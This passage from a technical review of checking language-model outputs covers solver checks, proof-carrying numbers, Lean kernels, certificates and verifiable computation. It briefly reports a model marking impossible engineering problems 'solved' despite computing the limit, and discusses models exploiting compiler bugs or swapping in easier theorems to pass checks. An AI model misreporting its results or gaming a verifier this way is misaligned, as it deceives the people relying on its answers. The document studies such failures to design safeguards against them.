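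Two matching formulas can both be wrong. If the model leaves the condition about ideal weight out of the first formula, the English version becomes "multiply by the patient's weight", and the second formula repeats the omission. A mismatch doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong either, since the error may have occurred in a later translation. Claude attributed more than half of its own mismatches to the last of the three translations.

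Amrollahi and colleagues separately used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. The model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that had passed the solver's check and 28% of those that had failed. These figures are rough because the model makes mistakes on legal text, but they suggest that passing the check is fairly weak evidence that a rule's meaning was preserved.

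### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Several models can also formalise the same text, and a solver can compare the results. Amazon Web Services sells a system that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about refunds, fees and similar rules. The paper on it first appeared as Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The figures below come from a later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues. The system works as follows:

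1. In advance, a language model turns the company's policy document into logical rules and a list of named variables. People can then inspect and correct them.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion, using those variables.
3. A solver compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules. It is valid if the rules and premises make it certain, invalid if they exclude it, and "satisfiable" if they allow it but don't require it.

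In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1, cost $0.60 each and are sold in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax "applies to the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

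Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is too much. With 15 credits, the fee is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The senior pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The system therefore does not classify the chatbot's answer as valid, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both did.

This verdict depends on reading "final expense" as what the visitor spends. If the park taxed the whole fee of $38.125 and left the limit on credits unchanged, the visit with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be right. The solver can't determine which tax the park meant.

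### What 99.4% soundness means

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but here soundness is a measured rate, equal to one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The system judged 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, making 1,689 decisions. An approval would have been right in 1,131 of them and wrong in 558.

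| System | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Language model as judge, three votes, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |

With three translations, the system approved only 14.9% of the answers it should have approved. An and colleagues report this percentage, known as recall, alongside soundness because a system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. They prefer soundness to the last column because a company wants to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. The last column, where about one approval in 18 was wrong, is more useful to a customer who has received an approved answer.

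Most of the improvement from requiring agreement came from approving less. If the system had used one translation and randomly discarded approvals until 179 were left, about 14 of those would have been wrong, for a soundness of 99.2%. Comparing three translations left 10 wrong approvals, probably because the models often misread a sentence in the same way. The comparison also covers only the chatbot's answer. The policy has a single formalisation, so if one of its rules is wrong, all three translations are checked against the same wrong rule.

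Low coverage matters less if the chatbot can try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The system itself judged the revised answers, so this doesn't show how many were right. Another test gives some evidence that the system remains strict when answers are revised. It included 14 questions that had no answer in the source document. After up to ten revisions, the system had approved an answer to one of them, compared with nine when a language model judged the answers by three votes.

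### A second formula from a grammar

The second statement can also come from a source that contains no language model. The English Resource Grammar is a hand-built, computer-readable description of English. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses fixed rules to turn the grammar's analyses of a sentence into logical formulas, one for each possible reading. If a solver finds a reading equivalent to the model's formula, the system certifies the formula. It rejects the formula only after a complete search of the readings finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

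"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book, possibly a different one, or that all of them read the same one. FOL-Proof certifies the formula for either reading, so the model's formula can be certified and still express the reading the user didn't mean.

Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy when the system doesn't abstain. They state that this relies on every reading that the grammar and the rules produce being an acceptable reading of the sentence. The method doesn't extend to medical formulas as it stands, because its logic has no functions and therefore no arithmetic.

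### Asking the person who knows

The user knows what the question means, so asking them is the most direct remedy. Asking also adds the user, and whatever describes the formula to them, to the trusted computing base. Amazon's system uses fixed templates to present its rules as English sentences, so that no language model can misdescribe them. It can also generate test cases from the rules.

An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy with 62 test questions. The system first approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. After a person revised the rules, it approved 20 of the 44 and no wrong ones. With only 20 approvals, the true share of approved answers that are wrong could still be as high as about 14%, and the reviser had already seen about two thirds of the questions. The work took several hours, partly because of ambiguities that no software could have settled, such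 as whether a passenger whose flight leaves five hours late can get a refund after travelling on it.

When more than one formula could apply, a good way to ask the user is to describe a case where the formulas give different results. A doctor can answer "This patient weighs more than his ideal weight. Should I use his actual or his adjusted weight?" more easily than a request to approve a program. For standard calculations, a hospital can settle such questions once, store each chosen formula under a name and let the model choose only from those names. If the reply includes the name, the doctor may notice a wrong choice.

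### Problems without a valid answer

A formula can return a number even when the question has no valid answer. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether 12 models notice this. A steel beam collapses above a certain load and a spinning disc bursts above a certain speed, so some questions about a beam or disc beyond its limit have no answer. Two separate solvers computed each limit, and Yang and Wang set the load or speed a known percentage above or below it. The models had to return the requested values with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

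| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible discs rejected (of 18) | Possible beams solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 20 |

Gemini 4 Argon scored low on impossible beams mainly because 15 of its calls produced no answer. Claude Opus 5 did answer, and poor calculation doesn't explain its errors, because it computed the limit accurately in all ten separate questions about it. In one reply, it said the load exceeded the collapse load, then gave a bending moment for the impossible state and reported "solved".

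The wording of the task partly explains this. Each beam had a single status covering four values, three of which were valid even beyond collapse. The text also left open an assumption about the middle support, and 14 of the 20 impossible beams became possible under a different assumption. But Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of the six that remained impossible.

Yang and Wang then asked Claude Opus 5 about 80 new beams and discs with the assumptions spelled out. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones, but when asked for full answers, it accepted 21 of the same 40. Access to Python made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible cases that Claude Opus 5 accepted with Python, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

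A designer can have the exact program make this comparison and withhold any value beyond the limit. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the status the model reports. Someone still has to know which limits apply and write them into the program, which is also part of formalisation.

### Deciding to call the program

In an ordinary conversation, the model also decides whether a question needs the exact program. Two rates describe how well it does this. Recall is the share of questions needing exact calculation for which it makes a call, and precision is the share of its calls that were needed. Low precision wastes time, but low recall is more dangerous because the user gets a number that looks computed but isn't.

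Mohsenvand trained a version of Sketchpad's model to make this decision, using about 3,150 artificial dialogues and 547 school word problems. About 30% of the dialogues required no calculation. To make a call, the model writes a block with one calculation per line, and the runtime adds the results to the text. Mohsenvand compared the trained model with the original, which was given four examples in its prompt.

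| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with four examples | 0.971 | 0.809 |
| Model trained to call | 0.994 | 0.989 |

In 1,000 questions that need a calculation, the original model would skip the call about 191 times and the trained model about 11 times. The 780 test items were new but came from templates, so recall could be lower on real users' questions.

The trained model made more mistakes in writing the calculation for the program to run. It wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in text, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. The error rate for word problems, about 7%, was several times the rate of skipped calls.

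The first test understated how much the training had weakened the model's reasoning on GSM8K. Mohsenvand had set a maximum acceptable drop of 2 points. The score fell by 1.6 points on 250 problems used during development, but this was the fifth version scored on them, so the best result may have been partly luck. On 1,069 fresh problems, the score fell by 5.8 points, from 54.9% to 49.1%. A designer who trains a model to use a calculator should reserve some problems for a single final test.

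Ordinary code can take over part of the decision. In *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026), the model first writes a complete plan of tool calls. Code then carries out the plan, a verifier checks the record of the run, and the model writes the final report. The model can leave the calculator out of the plan, but it can't skip a calculator call that the plan includes. Enabe compared this method with ReAct, in which the model chooses its next step after each tool result. Profile-Then-Reason gave more exactly correct answers in 16 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, while ReAct did better on tasks that required adapting to tool results.

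A hospital that needs only a few calculations can avoid having the model choose between them. If a doctor presses a button marked "creatinine clearance", the software always runs that calculation.

### How a correct result goes wrong in the reply

Suppose the program returns 25.24 mL/min and the model then writes the sentence for the doctor. The model could swap two digits and write 52.24. It could round to "about 30", which matters because the alarm limit is 30. It could also copy the number correctly but attach it to the wrong quantity, as in "his creatinine level is 25.24", or to the wrong patient.

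The simplest protection is a template, which is a fixed sentence, such as "Estimated creatinine clearance (Cockcroft-Gault): … mL/min", with a gap that code fills from the program's output. The model never handles the digits, the unit or the label. A template works for a single result but not for a page of explanation that mentions several results.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes tying each number in free text to a record of its source. Each record, called a claim, has an identifier and contains the quantity, the place or person it concerns, the date, the value and the unit. When the model writes a number, it adds the claim's identifier. Before the text appears on screen, display software looks up the claim and compares its value with the number in the text. If they match, the software adds a mark that the reader can open to see the source; otherwise, it adds a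 warning. A number without an identifier appears without a mark.

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, defines four ways in which a number may match:

- it equals the value in the claim;
- it equals that value after both are rounded to a stated number of decimals;
- it equals that value on another scale, such as thousands;
- it lies within a stated tolerance, and the text says "about" or something similar.

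The application chooses which of these to allow. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for Philippine economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software displayed a warning because it allowed only exact matches. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimals would have accepted the number.

Solatorio proves that a number can get the mark only if its claim exists and the values match under the chosen rule. The proof is short because the software gives the mark in no other case. The display software computes the mark itself, so a model can't change a number's status by typing "verified" next to it. The mark should still look different from anything the model can type, so that readers don't confuse the two.

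The rounding rule can accept wrong numbers. With rounding to whole numbers, 5.7 matches 6, as intended, but 6.4 also rounds to 6, so a reply that gave the growth rate as 6.4% would get the mark. The display software can prevent this by rounding the value and printing the result in place of the model's number.

The comparison also ignores the words around the number. If the model wrote that Thailand's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the claim for the Philippines, the number would still match. A reader who opened the mark would find the mistake, but many readers won't open it. The next table compares the two methods on the clearance, assuming that the program's result is stored as a claim and the rule allows rounding to two decimals.

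| Fault in the reply | Number tied to a claim | Template |
|---|---|---|
| 52.24 in place of 25.24 | **warning** | can't occur |
| "About 30" | **warning** | can't occur |
| 25.24 given as the creatinine level | passes | can't occur |
| A guess, without running the program | **no mark** | can't occur; the gap stays empty |

### What it costs to show only computed numbers

A designer can go further and require that every displayed number come from the program. The display software then omits any number without a valid claim. A skipped call is harmless in the sense of Lampson and colleagues, because the user gets no number rather than a guess. The trusted computing base now includes the display software instead of the model's decision to call and its copying of the result. Part of that software is the code that finds numbers in a text, which has to recognise "a quarter" and "twenty-five" as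 well as digits.

The main drawback is that replies contain many numbers that aren't results, such as the patient's age, the date of the blood test and the alarm limit, and each would need its own claim. So would any figure the model works out as it writes, such as "half of what it was in March". Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work. An exact program can compute them, but each one takes another call.

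The model also has to attach the identifiers reliably. Solatorio reports only that early experiments gave "reasonable recall". If, for illustration, a model attached the right identifier 95% of the time and its errors were independent, 26% of replies with six numbers would have at least one missing or wrong identifier. Under the strict rule, the software would have to hold back those replies or ask the model to rewrite them. The comparison itself takes very little computation, only one lookup per number.

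Even this rule covers only numbers, so the software would display "His kidneys are working normally" next to a correct clearance of 25.24. If the doctor is likely to act on such a sentence, code has to choose it too, from a fixed list of phrases for each range of results.

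## Designs that do not trust the component that produces an answer

Display software that compares each number in a reply with its source doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the reply. Many older designs work the same way. An unreliable component called the producer supplies an answer, and a small program called the checker accepts or rejects it. The producer often adds a certificate, data that helps the checker confirm the answer. A faulty producer can leave the user without an answer, but a correct checker will reject any wrong answer it supplies.

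### Proof assistants with a small kernel

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks them. Much of its code searches for proofs automatically, and this code is too long and intricate for anyone to be sure it has no bugs.

In the 1970s, Robin Milner and colleagues in Edinburgh built a theorem prover called LCF. It had a data type for theorems, and only a few functions, roughly one for each basic rule of logic, could create a value of that type. One such function takes the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The programming language stopped all other code from creating theorems, so any search for a proof had to call these functions to produce one. A bug in the search could waste time or miss a proof, but it couldn't produce a false theorem. These functions are the system's kernel. The trusted computing base consists of the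 kernel, the axioms and the programming language underneath.

Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn began in 1967, wrote out each proof in full as data. A sceptic can check such a proof with a separate program, even one they wrote themselves. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Lean works this way, and its kernel checks every finished proof, whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model wrote it.

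### Proofs about programs and certificates for results

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies the idea to programs from untrusted sources. An operating system may want to run someone else's code inside its kernel, the central part of the system, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. The operating system first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain areas of memory. The programmer then supplies a proof that the code obeys the policy. Necula and Lee call the combination proof-carrying code. Before running the program, the operating system works out from the code itself what the proof must show, then checks that the proof shows it.

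Proof-carrying code doesn't depend on who wrote the program, because the operating system checks a proof that the program obeys the policy. A digital signature would only identify the author, and even honest authors make mistakes. If someone alters the program in transit, the operating system rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program still obeys the policy. Like a sandbox, proof-carrying code restricts what a program may do but doesn't ensure that its answers are right.

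Certifying algorithms return evidence that their results are correct. For example, a program might return 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 48, along with the equation 12 = 2 × 48 − 84. Division confirms that 12 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 48 and 84 must also divide 2 × 48 − 84, which is 12. The check takes two divisions, a multiplication and a subtraction, and it works regardless of how the program found the answer. The residual check for systems of linear equations is similar, but it confirms an answer only to within a stated error.

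Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation in 1998 as a way to check each translation a compiler makes from a program into machine code. After every run, a validator compares the original program with the translated one and tries to prove that they do the same thing. If the compiler has replaced x × 8 with a shift of three binary places, the validator has to show that both give the same result for every x. The alternative is to prove that the compiler always preserves a program's meaning. Xavier Leroy's CompCert has such a proof, but the proof takes a great deal of work and covers only that compiler. With translation validation, the compiler can be as complicated as its developers like, but a validator that is too weak will reject some correct translations.

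### Finding a factor and ruling one out

A checker can verify an answer without knowing how it was found. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers between 2 and 65,537 whose product is 2,147,766,287. Fermat's method quickly finds 46,337 and 46,351. The next square above the product is 46,344² = 2,147,766,336, which is larger by 49, or 7², so the product equals 46,344² − 7² = (46,344 − 7) × (46,344 + 7). The checker only multiplies the two factors and confirms that both are in the range, so it would accept the same pair from a lucky guess.

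The number 1,073,741,789 is prime, so a checker has no factors to multiply to confirm the answer. If the number were composite, it would have a prime factor below 32,768, because 32,768² is larger than the number. The checker could try all 3,512 primes below that limit, but it would then be repeating the whole search.

A theorem can sometimes make an answer quicker to check. In 1975, Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. The certificate for 59 can use the sequence that starts at 1 and doubles at each step, keeping only the remainder after division by 59. If the sequence first returns to 1 after exactly 58 doublings, then 59 is prime, because the cycle would be shorter if 59 had factors. The checker can establish this without doing all 58 doublings, by confirming that 2^58 leaves the remainder 1, while 2^29 leaves 58 and 2^2 leaves 4. As 58 = 2 × 29, these remainders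 rule out every shorter cycle. The certificate must also show that 2 and 29 are prime. The checker therefore relies on Pratt's theorem as well as on arithmetic.

Both factoring questions come from *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026), which uses a more general kind of certificate for negative answers. Software rewrites the question as a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and a solver shows that no assignment meets them all. In a tiny example, the conditions could be "A or B", "A or not B" and "not A". The first two force A to be true, whatever B is, which contradicts "not A". The certificate lists such deductions in order, so a checker can follow them without searching.

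The certificate for the prime 1,073,741,789 takes up 17 megabytes, while the factors of the composite number took ten digits. Some negative answers have much smaller certificates. A certificate that no 64-bit number has the square 3 takes 18 bytes, because every square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, so checking the lowest binary digits is enough to rule out 3.

Kirsch checks these certificates with cake_lpr, a program with a machine-checked correctness proof. The trusted computing base for the solving step therefore consists of cake_lpr and the software that rewrote the question as true-or-false conditions, and does not include the solver.

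Even a good checker needs correct code around it. An earlier version of the system used a different checker and searched its output for the word "VERIFIED". That checker prints "NOT VERIFIED" on failure, which also contains the word, so the system accepted every certificate. Testing with only valid certificates would not have revealed the bug. The developers found it because their tests also submitted a false one.

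### Translating a question and carrying the answer back

Kirsch's system, hurdy-gurdy, answers questions such as "Can this program ever put 42 into this register?" Solvers can't process C programs directly, so the system translates them into machine code, then into a language for hardware verification, and finally into logical formulas. Each translation could introduce an error.

If the solver answers yes, it also returns a witness, a set of inputs that should produce the 42. The system translates these inputs back and runs the compiled program on them. If the 42 appears, the answer is right, even if the solver and every translator are faulty. Like multiplying the factors, the replay does not depend on how the system found the witness. It relies only on the interpreter, which executes the machine code step by step, and a little code around it.

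A no can't be replayed, since it concerns every possible input. The translations themselves then have to be right, so the system checks them separately. Let p be a program, T the translator, I_A and I_B the interpreters for the source and target languages, and Λ the program that expresses a target run in the terms of the source. The translation also declares which values it preserves, and π picks out those values. The translation passes for p if

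π(I_A(p)) = π(Λ(I_B(T(p)))).

Running the program directly must give the same declared values as translating it, running the translation and converting the result back. One test program jumped to an address that held no instruction. The interpreter halted there, but the translation kept running because its author had modelled only the instructions. Comparing the two runs located the difference at a particular step, in the value that records whether the program has halted.

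A chain of translations is only as reliable as its least reliable step, so each translation has a grade that describes the evidence behind it. The grade "checked" means that the system has compared the translation's input with its output. This comparison covers only the runs that the system has made, but a "no" answer is reliable only if the translation is right for all inputs. The system can't make this comparison for the C compiler, which gets the grade "reproducible", meaning only that it gives the same output every time. The checked part of the chain therefore starts at the compiled program.

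Each further check removes something from the trusted computing base:

| Check | No longer trusted | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs agree at every translation | The translators, for those runs | Programs that carry results back, interpreters, solver |
| Two independent routes agree | The carry-back programs on the part where the routes differ | Shared components, solver, absence of a common mistake |
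| Several solvers agree | Any single solver | Absence of a mistake common to the solvers |
| A checker accepts the certificate | The solvers | The certificate checker, the rewriting into true-or-false conditions |
| A witness replays on the source program | Everything above | The source interpreter, the replay code |

Two routes to an answer can agree because they share a mistake, just as two readers of a patient's note can. RISC-V machine code reaches the verification language by two routes, one based on the written manual and the other on a separate formal model. Both routes gave the right answer on all 78 test questions. But at one point in the project, the RISC-V interpreter and a translator both treated a multiplication instruction as an addition. Because their results matched, comparing them did not reveal the error, and only a manual audit found it.

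A later test planted six such shared mistakes. The comparison missed all of them, the route through the other formal model exposed four, and a simulator from outside the project exposed all six.

The tests also had to use values that would expose faults. In an early round, two kinds of binary shift looked identical because the test programs shifted only zeros. The strengthened tests caught all 55 faults planted in one translator, but other faults might still get through, as Kirsch points out.

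### A language model with and without the checks

Kirsch reports two small experiments with a leading language model. In one, the model answered 12 questions by reasoning alone, and separate copies of it answered the same questions with hurdy-gurdy. Both methods produced 12 correct answers. The unaided model factored 2,147,766,287 by Fermat's method and correctly gave 1,073,741,789 from memory as the largest prime below 2^30.

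A later experiment used eight harder questions, and the copies with access to the system had to find out for themselves how it worked. They answered all eight correctly. The unaided model answered seven correctly but mistook the prime 1,676,656,651 for a composite number. After trying to find factors for 34 minutes, it guessed that they existed because numbers in such tests usually have them. This was the only answer in which it expressed low confidence.

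One question out of eight doesn't show that the system makes the model more accurate. The comparison also favours the copies with the system, because it included the solvers that helped to establish the correct answers. Those copies could hardly give a wrong answer unless they misused the tools. The model tested was also from the same family as the models that built the system.

The better argument for the system is the evidence it gives users. In the earlier experiment, the unaided model gave all 12 answers with high confidence, so its confidence would not have revealed a wrong one. With hurdy-gurdy, a yes came with a replay or with agreement between two routes, and some of the noes came with a certificate. Most of the other noes held only for a stated number of steps. Before accepting a no, some copies also checked, without being told to, that the system could find a witness at all by asking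 a similar question whose answer had to be yes.

The paper discloses that Claude models wrote all of the code and most of the text, and that "no human reviewed either for semantic correctness". Kirsch contributed the architecture and decided what to build and claim. This is consistent with the paper's argument, since a reader can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, regardless of who found them.

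Claims that have no certificate are harder to trust. A script regenerates almost all of the numbers in the main evaluation, but a mistake in the script would produce the same wrong number every time. Lean has checked the core theorems, which is strong evidence that they follow from their assumptions. According to the disclosure, however, no person has confirmed that the formal statements match their descriptions in the text.

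### Machine-written programs for graphics processors

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to GPU kernels, the short programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Language models can write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them, and developers usually test them on sample inputs. LARK requires a Lean proof instead. The caption of its main diagram describes everything the models generate for a particular kernel as "trusted for nothing".

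Before any kernel arrives, people define in Lean how the processor behaves and what each instruction does. They do this once for each programming language, and LARK compares the definitions with real hardware. The task fixes the statement to prove: for every permitted input, the kernel finishes without a fault and its output equals that of a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for machine learning. The work on a given kernel then has three stages:

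1. LARK proves that no two threads (parts of the kernel that run at the same time) interfere with each other's data.
2. A language model divides the kernel into larger segments and proves that the divided version behaves like the original.
3. A language model proves that the segments together compute the same function as the reference program.

Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the model leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. In one example, a matrix multiplication kernel is missing one instruction that makes the threads wait for each other. One thread can then overwrite numbers that another is still reading. The kernel may pass every test because the threads usually finish in a harmless order, but the proof in stage 1 fails.

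GLM 5.3 completed the proofs for 10 of 12 basic kernels in two of the three languages and for 9 in the third. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the proofs for all five more complex kernels. In another test, LARK rejected all 42 kernels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately damaged. With GLM 5.3, a successful proof for a basic kernel took about 300 million input tokens on average.

LARK also accepted nine of ten kernels from published software. Almost all of the ten first had to be changed slightly in meaning, so the theorems are about the changed versions. The tenth contained a real conflict between threads. The conflict did not affect the result, because the kernel never used the value in question, but LARK still rejected the kernel because it is designed to reject some correct kernels rather than risk accepting faulty ones.

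The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding or overflow. Suppose a kernel adds up 4,096 ones in 16-bit floating point. That format has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 and the total stops there. LARK could still prove this kernel correct, because in exact arithmetic it returns 4,096. Ordinary tests have to catch the difference. For an exact program in the sense used here, such a proof would not be enough, because it establishes the formula but not the rounding.

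LARK still trusts a language model to write the Lean version of the PyTorch reference program, which no proof covers. The Lean version is separate from the kernel, and the developers test it in advance, but if it describes the wrong function, every proof for that task is about the wrong function. The trusted computing base also includes a well-known theorem about programs whose threads don't interfere, which LARK uses without proving it in Lean.

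### An exact engine that rejects bad steps

A checker can also intervene while the model is working. In *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a small language model with 135 million parameters plans proofs in elementary mathematics but does not write them. At each step it chooses an operation from a fixed list and fills in the arguments. An exact engine carries out the operation and returns the new state, or rejects it if the arguments are invalid. At the end, ordinary code turns the steps into a Lean proof, and Lean checks it.

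One of these operations helps prove that an expression is never negative by subtracting squares from it. For example, given 2x² − 8x + 15, if the model proposes 2(x − 2)², the engine subtracts it and is left with 7. The expression is therefore 7 more than twice a square, so it can't be negative. If the model proposes 2(x − 3)² instead, the remainder is 4x − 3, and the engine rejects the step because the remainder still contains x.

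The engine doesn't have to be part of the trusted computing base for the theorem. If a bug made it accept the bad square with a remainder of 7, the finished proof would contain a false equation, and Lean would reject it. The engine mainly keeps the model from doing arithmetic, because a long proof contains many numbers and a single wrong one can ruin it.

SCOPE proved 191 of 218 test problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a specialised model about 50 times as large, proved 18. The larger model had to write each whole proof itself, without an engine. SCOPE had also trained on problems of the same narrow types, all of which can be solved with its operations. The result therefore supports the division of work within that domain, but it isn't a fair comparison of the models.

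Checking made the model's mistakes harmless but no less frequent. An earlier version proved only 117 of the problems, and in all 101 failures the model first went wrong in the last step, which it chose from a state that was one step out of date. When Zhou and Li gave it the current state, the number of proofs rose to 191. A designer who adds a checker still has to find out why the producer fails, or users will get many refusals.

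### Fast evaluation in Lean and what it adds to the trusted base

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. To prove that 1,073,741,789 has no factor between 1 and 32,768, a mathematician could write a function that tries every candidate and returns "true" if none divides the number. Lean must then check that the function returns "true".

With the command `decide`, the kernel evaluates the function itself. It follows the definitions step by step, and the result is as trustworthy as any other proof. This works well for short calculations but can be far too slow for long ones.

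The command native_decide is much faster. According to Lean's documentation, it compiles the function, runs it, checks that the result is "true" and adds an axiom (a statement the kernel accepts without proof) asserting this. The kernel therefore does not check the calculation. The result's correctness depends on the compiler and everything the compiled program uses, including any faster routines that programmers have substituted for the original definitions.

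Lean's compiler is large and has had bugs, some of which made it possible to prove a false statement. Every other statement can then be proved from that one. *About native_decide* (Moreira-Rosa, 2025) notes that Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, doesn't allow the `native_decide` command. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can see whether a proof used the command. LARK accepts only Lean's standard axioms, so it also rules out the command.

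The faster command is reasonable for many practical purposes. A hospital's calculator runs as compiled code anyway, so its users already trust a compiler. A function that was not written to exploit bugs is also unlikely to trigger an obscure one. The risk grows when a language model submits thousands of attempted proofs and keeps whichever one passes, because this search can find a bug even if nobody intended it to.

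One compromise is to let fast, untrusted software do the search and to check only its certificate. Lean's bv_decide command handles questions about fixed-size binary numbers this way. An outside solver finds the certificate and bv_decide checks it, so nobody has to trust the solver. But bv_decide uses compiled code for the check, so the compiler is still in the trusted computing base. The certificate checker cake_lpr mostly avoids relying on the compiler because its correctness proof extends to the machine code that runs.

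### A correct answer to the question received

A proof that passes the kernel may still prove a different theorem from the one the reader expects. The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, then has the kernel or an external checker recheck it outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the person's file, according to an earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference.

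This protects against a producer that quietly swaps the theorem for an easier one, but not against a mistake in formalising the question.

Suppose a user asks for the factors of 2,147,766,287, and the model swaps the last two digits and passes 2,147,766,278 to the solver. The solver returns 2 and 1,073,883,139. The checker multiplies them, gets the number it received, and accepts the answer.

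## What verified designs assume about the component that asks

The checker correctly accepted the factors of 2,147,766,278, but it had no way to detect that the user had asked about a different number. Most verified designs have the same limit, because their guarantees start from an exactly stated question. These designs differ considerably in what they assume about whoever states it.

### A trusted client and an untrusted worker

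In verifiable computation, a weak computer (the client) sends a program and an input to a stronger one (the worker). The worker returns the output with a proof that the client can check in much less time than the calculation would take. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; the full version of a 2008 paper) gives the example of volunteers whose home computers search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains no such signs without searching it.

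Papers on the subject usually call the client the verifier and the worker the prover. In the plain wording of *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), the prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true statement but not of a false one. More exactly, for a program p, an input x and a claimed output y:

- a protocol is complete if the verifier accepts whenever y = p(x) and the prover follows the protocol;
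- it is sound if the verifier rejects with high probability whenever y ≠ p(x), whatever the prover does.

In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2. Forty independent repetitions lower that bound to 2^−40, about one in a trillion. These bounds hold even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

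Calculations with rounding need a more careful definition of correctness. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier proof systems for such calculations verify a rounded version and don't directly guarantee anything about the exact output. The paper's own protocol uses two error thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier accepts an honest prover's output if it is within Δ₀ of the exact value, and very probably rejects any output more than Δ away. Suppose the thresholds for a creatinine clearance were 0.005 and 0.01. The verifier would accept 25.24 from an honest prover, since it differs from the exact 530/21 by about 0.002, and would almost certainly reject 25.19. It could accept or reject 25.245, whose error lies between the thresholds.

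Both definitions take p and x as given. A small example shows where this matters in the protocol itself. A client has a list of four prices, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and wants a worker to add them. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after division by 101. They represent the list by the polynomial

g(a, b) = 2 + a + 3b + 2ab,

which gives the four prices when a and b are each 0 or 1. The worker claims that the sum is 18.

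1. The worker adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the result, s(a) = 7 + 4a. The client checks that s(0) + s(1) = 7 + 11 = 18.
2. The client picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and computes s(10) = 47.
3. The worker sends t(b) = g(10, b) = 12 + 23b. The client checks that t(0) + t(1) = 12 + 35 = 47.
4. The client picks another random number, say 3, and computes t(3) = 81. It then works out g(10, 3) from its own list and gets 81 as well, so it accepts.

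If the worker claims 19 instead, it has to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line matches the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers the client might pick. If the client picks any other number, the worker has to defend a false value in the third step, where its chance of escaping detection is again at most 1/101. The probability that the lie goes undetected is therefore at most 2/101.

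Adding four prices directly is quicker than using this method, called sum-check, which is useful for large calculations. Real systems choose their random numbers from far larger sets. Goldwasser and colleagues apply sum-check to a calculation layer by layer, which reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the input.

The client uses its own list only in the last step. If it has misread the third price as 6, both its polynomial and the request it sent contain the 6. An honest worker returns 19, and every check succeeds. A worker that knew the true prices and returned 18 would probably fail the checks. The protocol is therefore sound for the client's list, whether or not that list matches the invoice.

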